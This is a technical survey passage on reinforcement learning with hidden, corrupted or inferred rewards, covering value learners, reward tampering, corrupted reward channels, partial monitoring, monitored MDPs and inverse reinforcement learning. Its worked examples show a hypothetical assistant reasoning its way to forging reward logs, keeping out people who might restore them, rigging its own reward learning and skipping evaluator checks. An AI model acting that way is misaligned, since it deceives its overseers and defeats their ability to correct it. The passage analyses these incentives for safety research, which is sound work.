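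The simplest fix is to replace each hidden outcome with its expected value, given what the agent has seen. Alice would then maximise the number of lives she expects, based on her evidence, to have saved. If the agent forms its expectations correctly, this leaves the expected value of every policy unchanged but gives the wrong regret. In the folder example, if both worlds are equally likely, each folder has an expected reward of ½. An agent judged on expected reward therefore has zero regret whatever it does, although on average it loses half the available reward. Kosoy also objects that learning theory needs assumptions that make sense for lives saved but may make no sense for letters received. Kosoy's other objection is that if Alice and a second donor see different things, their rewards are functions of different observations, so there is no direct way to say that they want the same outcome.

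Daniel Dewey proposed value learners, agents that start with several candidate utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. The agent uses evidence to judge how likely each candidate is to be right, and chooses actions by their average score across the candidates, weighted by those likelihoods. A reward signal can serve as evidence, but the agent's goal is not to get a high signal.

Kosoy illustrates the practical difference with Clippy, an agent that values paperclips. Clippy can pull levers on a closed box to shape the scrap metal inside, and it can open a shutter to look. But opening the shutter also makes the machinery thrash and ruin the paperclips. To have many paperclips, Clippy must keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it usually can't see whether it has succeeded. An agent that valued seeing paperclips would do better to tape a picture of them to the window.

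### When tampering with the signal pays

Suppose an AIXI-like assistant maximises the total score in a log file, and 95% of its honest summaries score 1. Summarising 1,000 reports honestly gives an expected total of 950. If it can instead spend ten reports getting access to the file and then enter a 1 for each of the rest, the expected total is 990. It also gains by keeping out anyone who might restore the file. Its reasoning is sound, because its objective is to maximise the number in the file.

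*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information into a score, from tampering with the information it receives. For the first kind, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) recommends current-RF optimisation, in which the agent compares plans by scoring every predicted future with its current reward function. A plan to install a function that always returns 1 then gains nothing, because the current function still scores that future from the information it would receive there.

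Having the agent judge the future by its present reward function does not protect that function's inputs. If the function gives a point for every "accurate" entry in the log, the agent still gains by forging entries. To remove that incentive, the function has to score what the agent believes about the summaries, and the agent has to recognise that an entry it forged is not evidence that a summary is accurate. Such an agent may also have a reason to stop the designers from correcting its reward function, much as Byrnes's drug-avoider guards against a change of values.

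Agents that learn their reward while they act can also tamper by influencing what they learn. Suppose the assistant thinks a client is equally likely to want thorough summaries, for which it could earn a reward of 0.6 per report, or short ones, for which it could earn 1. If it asks a neutral question and adopts the answer as its goal, it expects 0.8 per report. If it words the question so that 90% of clients say "short", it expects 0.96, so it has an incentive to ask the leading question.

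*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot steer it in this way. The paper finds that agents with riggable learning processes may also refuse to learn, or choose actions that are worse under every reward function they consider possible. An assistant that treats the client's answer as evidence about a preference the client already had gains nothing by asking the leading question, because the probability it assigns to "short", averaged over the possible answers, stays at 50% however it phrases the question.

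A value learner therefore has a reason to tamper unless its goal refers to facts outside the signal, it knows when evidence is fake, and it cannot change what counts as the right answer. Even then, it can be mistaken about the reward.

### Learning from a corrupted signal

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask what an agent can learn when some of its scores may be wrong. They add a corruption function C to a Markov decision process. In state s, the true reward is R(s), between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

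R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)).

In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In that state, C returns an observed reward of 1 whatever the true reward is.

Their impossibility theorem is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy can have. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. A policy cannot tell the two apart, so if it earns G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the original. The most that any policy could earn in the mirror image is then t −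 m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, the largest possible regret in the original, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

So if the robot leaves the shower and bakes cakes, the reading for cakes might be the false one. This is unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the readings and the true reward. The results are more informative under milder assumptions. Everitt and colleagues next suppose that only a few states are corrupt, there are no traps, the agent can stay wherever it likes, and high rewards are common. They consider an agent that uses the readings only as evidence about the true reward.

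An agent can fail almost completely even when few states are corrupt. Suppose there are 100 states, with rewards from 0.01 to 1, and at most two are corrupt. After visiting them all, the agent settles on the state that looks best to it. The same readings could have come from an environment where that state is truly worth 0.01 and the state with the lowest reading is worth 1, since only those two readings would have to be false. In that environment, the agent gets 0.99 less reward per step than it could, forever. It can't discover the mistake because it can read each state's reward only in that state, so no other observation contradicts a false reading.

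Feedback about other states provides the missing check. Suppose the assistant can work on either of two servers, A and B, which use different software to read reports. The score for work done on A is 0 and the score for B is 1, and at most one server displays false scores. If each server shows only its own score, three possibilities remain:

- Both scores are correct, and only B produces accurate summaries.
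- A's score is false, and both servers produce accurate summaries.
- B's score is false, and neither does.

Now suppose each server displays both servers' scores, and both displays show 0 for A and 1 for B. These scores could be wrong only if both displays were false, so the assistant knows that B is better.

The agent can learn the true reward in a finite expected time if it can check each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. If at most two states are corrupt, checking from five is enough, since at least three of them must be right. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only when there is no corruption. The researchers think that careful human evaluations in a secure laboratory could meet it, as could learning values from stories, which can describe any situation from almost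 anywhere.

The condition works for faulty sensors because their errors depend on where the agent is, but an evaluator's errors may depend on the summary instead. If the evaluator wrongly approves fluent summaries, asking about the same summary from five different servers will get the same wrong answer each time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgement probably needs different assumptions.

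When richer feedback is unavailable, one proposal is for the agent to pick at random among states with high observed rewards. If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the agent sets its threshold at about 0.97, which at least 32 states will pass under the proposal's assumptions. The agent is then unlikely to pick the corrupt state, and its average regret is at most about 0.06. This guarantee depends on genuinely good states being much more common than corrupt ones.

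### Whether hiding the reward makes an agent safer

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can have a motive to tamper with its reward signal even if it treats the signal only as evidence about its goal. They analyse an idealised planner that has to infer its goal from what it observes. People send it a high reward to indicate that something in the world pleases them, and it must work out what that is. It may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that. For example, if every approved summary came with a high score, the data fit "make accurate summaries" and "make the score high" equally well. A written explanation would not resolve this, because it would be another message with the same ambiguity.

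The assistant can have a reason to tamper with the score even if it thinks the wrong reading is unlikely. Suppose it gives the score hypothesis a probability of 1%, and its honest summaries are accurate 95% of the time and scored correctly. It then expects a reward of 0.95 per report under either hypothesis. If it fixes the score at 1 and keeps writing equally good summaries, it expects 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9505. The gain is tiny, but nothing outweighs it if tampering takes no effort or resources and has no side effects.

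Tampering usually has a downside because it destroys a source of information. If the assistant's accuracy drops to 94% without honest feedback, tampering is worth about 0.941, which is less than leaving the feedback alone. Tampering would be the better choice only if the score hypothesis had a probability above one in six. But this protection lasts only while the assistant has something to learn from the feedback. After that, it loses nothing by fixing the score unless people can detect the change and respond.

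In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This conclusion is much stronger than the ambiguity alone can support. It also requires the agent to take the score hypothesis seriously, plan rationally on it, and be capable enough to secure the signal against everyone who would object. Turner's argument casts doubt on the first two requirements, because a network trained by policy gradients may never form explicit hypotheses about its goal. The argument is less reassuring about a system deliberately built to infer a goal and plan for it.

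Removing the numerical signal does not remove the ambiguity either. Cohen and colleagues include inverse reinforcement learning among the remedies that concern them, and the corrupted-channel paper gives an example of how it could fail. An agent watches a person in two states and, because of a sensor fault in one of them, always sees the person choosing to stay there. The agent cannot tell from its observations whether the person likes that state or the sensor is faulty. If it considers a fault less likely, it moves there and stays, even when the person would have preferred the other state. Everitt and colleagues note that this example had to be far more contrived than the one about the robot in the shower, so agents that learn from behaviour may be less vulnerable.

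## When a hidden reward can be learned, and at what cost

An agent can sometimes learn a reward it never sees, provided its feedback is truthful and depends on the reward in some way. Theorists have worked out exactly when this is possible, and how fast regret then grows, for problems in which the agent faces the same choice every round and its actions don't affect later rounds. The results are less complete for problems in which actions can change the agent's situation, but similar rates appear there.

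### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring is a form of online learning in which the learner may not see even its own loss. Two tables define a game. The loss matrix L contains the loss L(a, i) of each action a under each possible outcome i, and the feedback matrix Φ contains the symbol Φ(a, i) that the learner sees. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use this protocol:

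1. The learner receives both matrices.
2. The environment secretly fixes an outcome for each of the T rounds.
3. In each round, the learner picks an action a and sees the symbol Φ(a, i). It sees neither the outcome i nor the loss L(a, i).

Regret is again the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. Bandit feedback is the special case in which the two matrices are equal. Under full information, every action produces a different symbol for each outcome, so the learner can always tell which outcome occurred.

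The classification theorem is about the best possible learner facing the worst possible sequence of outcomes. Its expected regret can grow in only four ways:

| Class | Regret over T rounds | At T = 1,000,000 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One action is best whatever happens. |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 | All neighbouring actions are locally observable. |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | All neighbouring actions are globally observable, but some are not locally observable. |
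| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | Some neighbouring actions are not globally observable. |

These figures omit constants, and the easy rate also omits logarithmic factors. No finite game falls between the classes, so none has a worst-case rate of, say, T^(3/5). Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011) proved this for almost all games with two outcomes in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the proof for every finite game.

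The conditions in the table come from the fact that a learner doesn't need to know how much each action loses. It only needs to know how much more one action loses than another. Two actions a and b are globally observable if there is a function v, which gives a number for each combination of action and symbol, such that for every outcome i

Σ_c v(c, Φ(c, i)) = L(a, i) − L(b, i),

where the sum runs over all the actions c. A learner that has such a function can pick its actions at random, choosing c with probability P(c), and record v(c, Φ(c, i))/P(c) for the one it picked. The recorded number is then right on average, for the same reason that EXP3's estimates are.

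Global observability lets the learner compare two actions by playing any actions it likes, however much they lose. Local observability is stricter. Each action is best for some range of outcome frequencies, which may be empty, and two actions a and b are neighbours if their ranges share a border. Neighbours a and b are locally observable if the learner can compare them using only actions that are best on that border, which always include a and b themselves. When a and b are nearly tied, and therefore hard to tell apart, the learner loses almost no reward by comparing them.

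### Three small games

Apple tasting is named after an orchard that has to sort out its rotten apples. The orchard takes a loss of 1 if it sells a rotten apple or tastes a healthy one, which it then can't sell. It learns whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. The assistant faces the same problem if it can either send a draft summary straight to the client or hold it back for the evaluator, who checks the draft and replaces it if necessary. Suppose that checking an accurate draft wastes 1 unit of the evaluator's time, and that the assistant can't tell accurate drafts from inaccurate ones beforehand.

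| Action | Loss if the draft is accurate | Loss if it is inaccurate | What the assistant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it | 0 | 1 | "Sent", either way |
| Hold it for a check | 1 | 0 | Whether the draft was accurate |

The difference in loss between sending and holding is −1 for an accurate draft and +1 for an inaccurate one. The check reveals whether the draft is accurate, so v can be −1 when the evaluator finds it accurate, +1 when the evaluator finds it inaccurate, and 0 when the assistant sends the draft. Sending is best if fewer than half the drafts are inaccurate, and holding is best if more than half are. The two actions are equally good at exactly one half, which makes them neighbours. Because the informative action is one of them, the game is locally observable and therefore easy.

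A rough calculation shows where √T comes from. Suppose sending is better than checking by a margin of Δ per draft. The assistant needs about 1/Δ² checks to detect this, and it loses Δ on each one, so it loses about 1/Δ in total. If it never finds out, it loses up to ΔT over T drafts. The two losses are equal when Δ = 1/√T, which makes each of them √T. Over a million drafts, the hardest margin is 0.001, and the regret is about 1,000.

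In the costly-query game, the assistant has to label each draft as accurate or inaccurate, and it can find out the right label only by taking a penalty. Antos and colleagues describe the same game with a spam filter that has to classify emails, where bothering the user for the right label carries the same penalty as a mistake.

| Action | Loss if the draft is accurate | Loss if it is inaccurate | What the assistant sees |
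|---|---|---|---|
| Label it "accurate" | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Label it "inaccurate" | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Ask the evaluator | 1 | 1 | Whether the draft is accurate |

The two labels are neighbours, and they are globally observable because asking reveals the difference between their losses. When half the drafts are inaccurate, the labels tie, each with an average loss of ½ per draft, while asking has a loss of 1. Asking is never the best action, so the labels are not locally observable and the game is hard.

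Detecting a margin of Δ still takes about 1/Δ² queries, but each query now adds at least ½ more regret than picking a label, however small the margin is. Detecting the margin therefore adds regret of order 1/Δ², compared with ΔT for not detecting it. These are equal when Δ is T^(−1/3), and the regret is then of order T^(2/3). Over a million drafts, the hardest margin is 0.01, and the assistant has to ask about 10,000 times to detect it.

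If the evaluator leaves, the assistant can only choose between the two labels, and it sees nothing after choosing either one. Any function v then adds up to the same total for accurate and inaccurate drafts, so it can't match the difference in loss between the labels, which is −1 for one kind of draft and +1 for the other. The labels are therefore not even globally observable, and the game is hopeless. As in the earlier two-folder example, the assistant's worst-case regret is at least T/2, or 500,000 over a million drafts.

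How hard the game is depends on the loss from a query as well as on whether a query is available. Lattimore and Szepesvári analyse the same game with a query loss of c instead of 1. If c is above ½, the game is hard. If c is 0.4, asking is the best action whenever between 40% and 60% of the drafts are inaccurate, because either label would then lose at least 0.4. The assistant can therefore compare its options near a tie without extra loss, and the game is easy. If c is 0, the assistant can always ask, and the game is trivial. If c is ½, asking is never better than both labels but ties with them when half the drafts are inaccurate. Antos and colleagues had to leave out borderline games like this one, which Lattimore and Szepesvári later showed is also easy.

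A query doesn't help if the answer doesn't depend on the outcome. If the evaluator approves every fluent draft and all the drafts are fluent, the assistant gets the same answer whether or not the draft is accurate, so the game is hopeless for any positive query penalty. Random mistakes do much less harm. If the evaluator gives the wrong answer 30% of the time regardless of the draft, the share of approvals still rises above one half exactly when most drafts are accurate. The assistant needs about six times as many queries as it would without mistakes, because they shrink the distance between the share of approvals and one half to 40% of its size.

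The theorem also assumes that the learner knows both matrices, so it knows in advance which symbols mean that it has made a mistake. An assistant that doesn't know whether its evaluator judges accuracy or fluency would also have to learn what the feedback means.

### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Partial monitoring has no states, so it can't describe an agent that has to go somewhere, or take several actions in sequence, to find out how well it is doing. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* adds states, and begins with a formal version of the two folders. The agent starts in a state with a reward of ½. One action always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it sees the same thing in every state, so it can't observe the reward.

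The previous section mentioned that replacing a hidden reward with its expected value gives the wrong regret, and this example shows why. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen so far, and define the replacement as

ER(h) = E[R(s) | h],

the average reward of the states it might be in. Averaging ER over all histories gives the average of R, so every policy keeps its expected utility. But regret also depends on a reference agent that knows which action is good. If γ = 0.9 and either action is equally likely to be the good one, the reference agent earns a total of 9.5, while the learner expects 5. After the replacement, the reference agent gets only 5 as well, because ER assumes that nobody knows which action is good, and the regret disappears.

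Kosoy instead rules out unobservable rewards by defining reward as a function of the instrumental state. An instrumental state is a complete description of how the environment would respond, and with what probabilities, to anything the agent might do from then on. Two situations that no experiment could tell apart are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. In the example above, all three states are one instrumental state, so they cannot have rewards of 0, ½ and 1.

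An instrumental reward function R has to be continuous, which means roughly that differences appearing only in the very distant future can change the reward only slightly. It also has to be affine:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν),

where pμ + (1 − p)ν is the state in which the environment behaves like μ with probability p and like ν otherwise. To see why, imagine a sealed letter that turns out to be an approval with probability q. A reward of q satisfies the condition, but a reward of q² doesn't. A letter with q = ½ would have a reward of ¼, whereas a coin toss between a certain approval and a certain rejection would have an average reward of ½. No experiment can distinguish these two cases, so the difference in reward would depend on something unobservable.

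The main theorem about instrumental reward functions connects them to experiments. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score r(h) for whatever the agent has done and seen by then. The average score of any experiment is an instrumental reward function. Conversely, every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 is the average score of some experiment, so that experiment's score is an unbiased estimate of the reward.

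Suppose a summary makes 20 claims and the true reward is the fraction that are correct. The assistant can pick one claim at random, look it up in the report, and record 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. If 19 claims are correct, the result is 1 with a probability of 95%, so the average result equals the true reward of 0.95. If the reward is instead 1 only when all 20 claims are correct, the assistant may need a longer experiment that checks every claim. Under the theorem, the experiment can also destroy what it measures, because the estimate refers to the state at the start. Clippy can find out how many paperclips the box contained by opening the shutter, even though this ruins them.

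The regret bound covers a simpler case in which the agent sees its state but doesn't know the reward for being in it. The ball-sorting robot is in this position until it has weighed a gold ball and a silver one. After that, it can work out the reward of any arrangement by looking.

As γ approaches 1, the bound on the average regret per step is a constant times

∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))].

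Here t is the longest expected duration of the experiment that estimates the reward, and τ measures how much total reward an agent can lose by starting in the worst state instead of the best. D₁ and D₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. They are small for the robot because only two reward functions are possible. Making the experiment eight times as long at most doubles the bound.

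Roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps matter to the agent, so multiplying the average regret by H gives a total that can be compared with the earlier rates. This total is of order H^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, which is the same power as in the costly-query game. When the agent can see its reward, the corresponding bound is of order √H.

The algorithm behind the bound also resembles a learner that gives something up for each query. It is a version of posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for an episode as though it were true, and then draws again. Kosoy adds a reward experiment between episodes. Frequent experiments take up time, but they shorten the period in which the agent pursues the wrong reward. The best episode length grows as H^(1/3), where H is the horizon. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with a horizon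 of a million steps experiments about once every 100 steps, or 10,000 times in all.

The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and a true environment drawn from the agent's prior beliefs. The experiment must have a bounded expected length, and τ must be finite. Requiring τ to be finite rules out traps. The formula describes only the limit of very long horizons. The full bound has another term that depends on how complicated the environment's dynamics could be. Kosoy warns that this term could be significant in practice, because a realistic model may have exponentially many states.

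Assuming that there are no traps rules out environments where the agent can be destroyed. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. Whether the person survives should matter, but a destroyed robot can't observe it. The natural way to model destruction is that the robot sees the same blank signal forever. Every way of being destroyed is then the same instrumental state with the same reward, so the robot can't prefer being destroyed while saving the person to being destroyed without saving them. Kosoy suggests that advice from a mentor might solve this problem, but leaves the proof to future work.

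### Paying to see the reward

The simplest experiment is to query the reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that see their reward only when they query it, at a fixed cost c per query. In a clinical trial, for example, the rewards are patient outcomes, and measuring them requires an expensive test. The agent receives the reward whether or not it queries, and tries to maximise its total reward minus its total query cost.

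For a bandit problem in which each option has a fixed average reward, the regret over n rounds is

E[Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)],

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent paid to see it and 0 otherwise. This is a partial monitoring game of the hard class, so the worst-case regret is of order n^(2/3), compared with √n for ordinary bandits.

The best plan is to query for a while and then stop for good. If the agent skips a query, it learns nothing and has fewer rounds left to use an answer, so a query that wasn't worth making in one round can't be worth making in the next.

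Deciding when to stop checking rewards is much harder. If each reward is 0 or 1, an agent can in principle calculate the best stopping rule by working backwards from the last round, but with K options and n rounds, the number of possible situations grows as n^(2K). With six options and 10,000 rounds, that is 10⁴⁸. A natural shortcut is to check another reward only if that one result is likely to change the agent's choice, but this makes the agent stop too early. Suppose 14 of method A's 20 checked summaries were accurate, and 10 of method B's 20. One more check can't change which method looks better, so the agent stops, although 30 more checks might reverse the order.

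Krueger and colleagues propose an algorithm that looks further ahead. It estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the current best one. It queries only if the total cost of those queries is less than an adjustable multiple of the expected regret from committing to the current best option.

The researchers compared the new algorithm with several alternatives in simulations of 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50. The alternatives included a method that estimates the value of several queries at once, one that queries with probability 1/t in round t, and one that stops querying when its bandit algorithm has only one option left. The new algorithm never quite beat all the others, but it was more reliable across the two query costs. In a test with six options whose average rewards ranged from 0.4 to 0.7, at a query cost of 2, its average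 regret was slightly lower than that of a method with a stopping time fixed in advance, and it was much less sensitive to tuning.

The amount of reward an agent gives up for each answer affects whether asking is worthwhile. In that test, the best option had an average reward of 0.7 and the next best 0.5, so choosing the second for all 10,000 rounds would lose about 2,000. An agent that gave up 2 per answer could get 200 answers for a total of 400. At 50 per answer, just 40 answers would lose as much reward as the mistake they were meant to prevent.

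In an environment with states, an agent can make fewer queries by asking only about rewards that could affect its decisions. It can learn how its actions change the state without querying any rewards, so it can explore first and query later. It also has no reason to query a state it can't avoid, such as the starting position in chess. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment shaped like a long Y, in which the agent should query only the two states at the end of the fork because it has to pass through all the others.

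*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, an environment called Early Fork. The paths separate at the first step, so every later reward helps the agent choose a path, and it should query everywhere. The paper treats querying, which carries a penalty, as a decision problem in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state, so querying is an action like any other.

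These models assume that someone is always available to answer immediately, that every question carries the same penalty, and that the agent can ask only about what it is currently doing. A real evaluator may be asleep or may need to see the original report, and the agent may have to act in advance to make an answer possible.

### Monitored Markov decision processes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) removes these restrictions. It splits the agent's world into an environment, which generates the true rewards, and a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees them. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. For the assistant, the monitor's state could be whether the evaluator is in the office, its actions could be asking for a check or not asking, and its reward could be minus the price of the evaluator's time.

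At each step, the agent chooses an action for the environment and one for the monitor. The environment produces a reward r^E and the monitor produces a reward r^M. The agent sees r^M, but instead of r^E it receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means no reward was shown. It still aims to maximise the discounted sum of r^E + r^M, including every r^E it didn't see.

The symbol ⊥ is different from a reward of 0. Suppose a household robot gets −10 for spilling water when its owner is at home and ⊥ when the owner is out. If it treats ⊥ as 0, it will conclude that spilling water in an empty house is harmless. It may also learn to avoid its owner, or to break the sensors that report on it. In the monitored model, neither helps, because the monitor affects only what the robot sees, and the true reward for a spill is −10 either way. A robot that learned about spills while its owner was at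 home can apply the lesson when the owner is out.

An optimal policy always exists, because the definition of the best policy refers only to the rewards and not to whether the agent sees them. Learning that policy is another matter. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, list the conditions under which a variant of Q-learning is known to find it:

- The agent can get from any combination of state and action to any other.
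- For every environment reward, there is some situation in which the monitor shows it.
- The monitor is truthful, so it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

If the monitor never shows some reward that matters, the problem can be hopeless in the same way as the labelling game without an evaluator.

Even when all three conditions hold, common methods of exploration can fail. *Beyond Optimism* illustrates this with a robot in a corridor that has a small coin close by on the left and a large one far away on the right. The robot can see a coin's value only if it first presses a button that switches on the monitor, and it loses reward while the monitor is on. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, since the coin counts whether or not the robot sees its value. But to find out which coin is larger, the robot has to press the button at least once.

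Optimistic exploration, a standard approach, assumes that anything the agent hasn't tried is very good. Normally the agent tries it, sees a disappointing reward, lowers its estimate and tries something else. But when the robot in the corridor takes the left-hand coin, it sees ⊥, so it has no reason to lower its estimate. Suppose it assumes a reward of 100 for each coin, with the left coin one step away, the right coin eight steps away, and γ = 0.9. By the robot's estimate, going left is then worth 100 and going right about 48. Pressing the button would only lower the return. The robot therefore takes the small coin every time and never learns what either coin is worth.

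More frequent rewards don't fix this. If every empty square gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin, the robot gets plenty of informative feedback but still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner. Posterior sampling on its own has a similar weakness. It always does what would be best if the agent knew it was in a particular one of the environments it considers possible, and an agent that knew this would have no reason to give up reward for information about which environment it was in. This is why Kosoy's algorithm needs separate periods for experiments.

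Parisi and colleagues instead direct exploration by counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state, including the monitor's states. If the least-tried combination has been tried N times after t steps, the agent compares ln t / N with a fixed threshold. When the ratio is above the threshold, the agent takes the quickest route it knows to that combination, so it will press the button simply because it hasn't done so often enough. Otherwise, it does what looks best. With a threshold of 1, it has to try every combination 7 times by step 1,000 and 14 times by step 1,000,000, so exploration takes up less and less of its time.

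The researchers proved that this agent eventually finds the optimal policy. In small test environments, some with hidden rewards and some without, it did better than existing methods. But the proof doesn't show how long learning takes, and it excludes traps by assuming that the agent can always get from one situation to another.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) present an agent that builds a model of the environment and the monitor. It uses one procedure to make sure it sees every reward it can and another to plan. They prove the first bound for this setting on how well an agent performs after a finite amount of experience. In more than four dozen benchmarks, their agent learned faster than earlier algorithms, and its advantage was larger when it knew in advance how the monitor worked.

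The same algorithm has a guarantee for problems where some rewards never appear. In these problems, the agent aims for a minimax-optimal policy, which does as well as possible in the worst case the agent can't rule out. Suppose one folder is known to give a reward of 0.4, and another gives a reward between 0 and 1 that is never observed. The agent uses the first folder. This is sensible, but it doesn't make the hidden reward easier to learn. If the second folder's reward is 1, the agent gets 0.6 less than it could have every time.

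These methods are not yet suited to a real summarising assistant. An agent that counts its visits to each state needs to see the same states again, but an assistant receives new reports every day. It would have to generalise from the summaries the evaluator checked to unchecked ones. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies this problem and warns that people shouldn't rely solely on such methods, which are meant to complement human judgement.

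The requirement of a truthful monitor is also hard to meet with human evaluators. An evaluator who is too busy to check a summary gives the assistant a ⊥, which it can plan around. An evaluator who approves a fluent but inaccurate summary gives it a false 1. Once the assistant is confident in its estimate of what the evaluator wants, the policy that looks best is often to stop giving up reward for checks, just as the robot leaves the button alone. If it has learned to value fluency, it then misses the checks that might have exposed the mistake.

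## Inferring the reward from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning

When nobody reports the reward, an agent may still be able to watch someone who knows what it is. An experienced analyst who summarises reports leaves a record of which chapters she opened, what she checked and when she submitted. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to work out from such a record what she was aiming for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the problem in 1998. The usual protocol is:

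1. An expert acts in a Markov decision process. Her policy π depends on a reward function R.
2. The learner observes the states she visits and the actions she takes. It never sees R.
3. The learner knows, or assumes, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ.
4. The learner outputs a reward function that explains her behaviour.

With enough observations, the learner can estimate π by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. Working out what π implies about R is harder, so theorists usually assume that the learner already knows π exactly.

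A learner could also copy the expert's actions without inferring a reward, but inferring one may let it outperform her or act sensibly in situations she never faced. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard for success depends on the purpose. The inferred reward must match the expert's real one if the purpose is to find out what a person wants, but not if it is only a tool for better imitation.

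Most of this section uses one small example. The analyst starts with an unopened report. She can submit a summary based on the title page, for a reward of 0.5. Or she can read the report, for a reward of 0, and then submit a summary, for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, reading first is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she reads.

### Which rewards fit the behaviour

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell gave an exact condition for a reward to make a policy optimal. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the expert can expect from state s if she follows π. Then π is optimal if, in every state, her usual action is at least as good as taking any other action a once and then returning to π:

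R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sums run over the possible next states s′. Ng and Russell assumed that the reward depends only on the state, so the two R terms cancel and only the comparison of next states remains.

The all-zero reward always passes this test. If R is 0 everywhere, V is too, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for every action. Someone who wants nothing has no reason to act differently, so any behaviour is consistent with her wanting nothing. Many other rewards also pass. In the example, the only constraint on the three unknown rewards is that the reward for reading plus 0.9 times the reward for submitting afterwards must be at least the reward for submitting unread.

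Ng and Russell chose, from the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, the one under which that policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, but the margin is a rule for breaking ties, and nothing in the demonstrations shows that the true reward has a large margin.

### Experts who make mistakes

Bayesian methods start with a probability for each candidate reward and update it as the expert acts. They need a model of how likely she is to take each action under each candidate. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which

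P(a | s) is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. For the analyst, Q is 0.4 higher for reading than for not reading, so if β = 5 she reads 88% of the time.

Suppose the learner considers one other possibility, that she cares about speed and values submitting unread 0.4 more than reading. She would then read only 12% of the time. Each time she reads, the odds in favour of accuracy over speed rise by a factor of about 7.4, so three readings in a row raise them about 400-fold. The all-zero reward also becomes less likely relative to accuracy. Under it she would read half the time, which makes three readings in a row over five times less likely than under the accuracy reward.

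Maximum-entropy methods, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, pick the most random pattern of behaviour that matches the statistics of the demonstrations, such as how often the expert visits each kind of state. Many patterns could match, and picking the most random one assumes as little as possible beyond the data. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to its total reward. A later version models the expert as maximising her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. Skalse and Abate give a reason why people might behave roughly like this. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes may take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would lose more time than the faster route saves.

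### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Even perfect knowledge of such an expert's policy doesn't determine her reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits the maximum-entropy model. Pick any function v that gives a number for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy and has v as the expert's value function:

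f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where λ is the weight of the randomness bonus. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 10 are the values of v, and the learner can set them however it likes.

The ambiguity arises because an action reflects both its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to, and the expert's choices reveal only the two combined. Cao and colleagues note that the original maximum-entropy method in effect makes v constant, which treats the expert as if she considered only the immediate reward.

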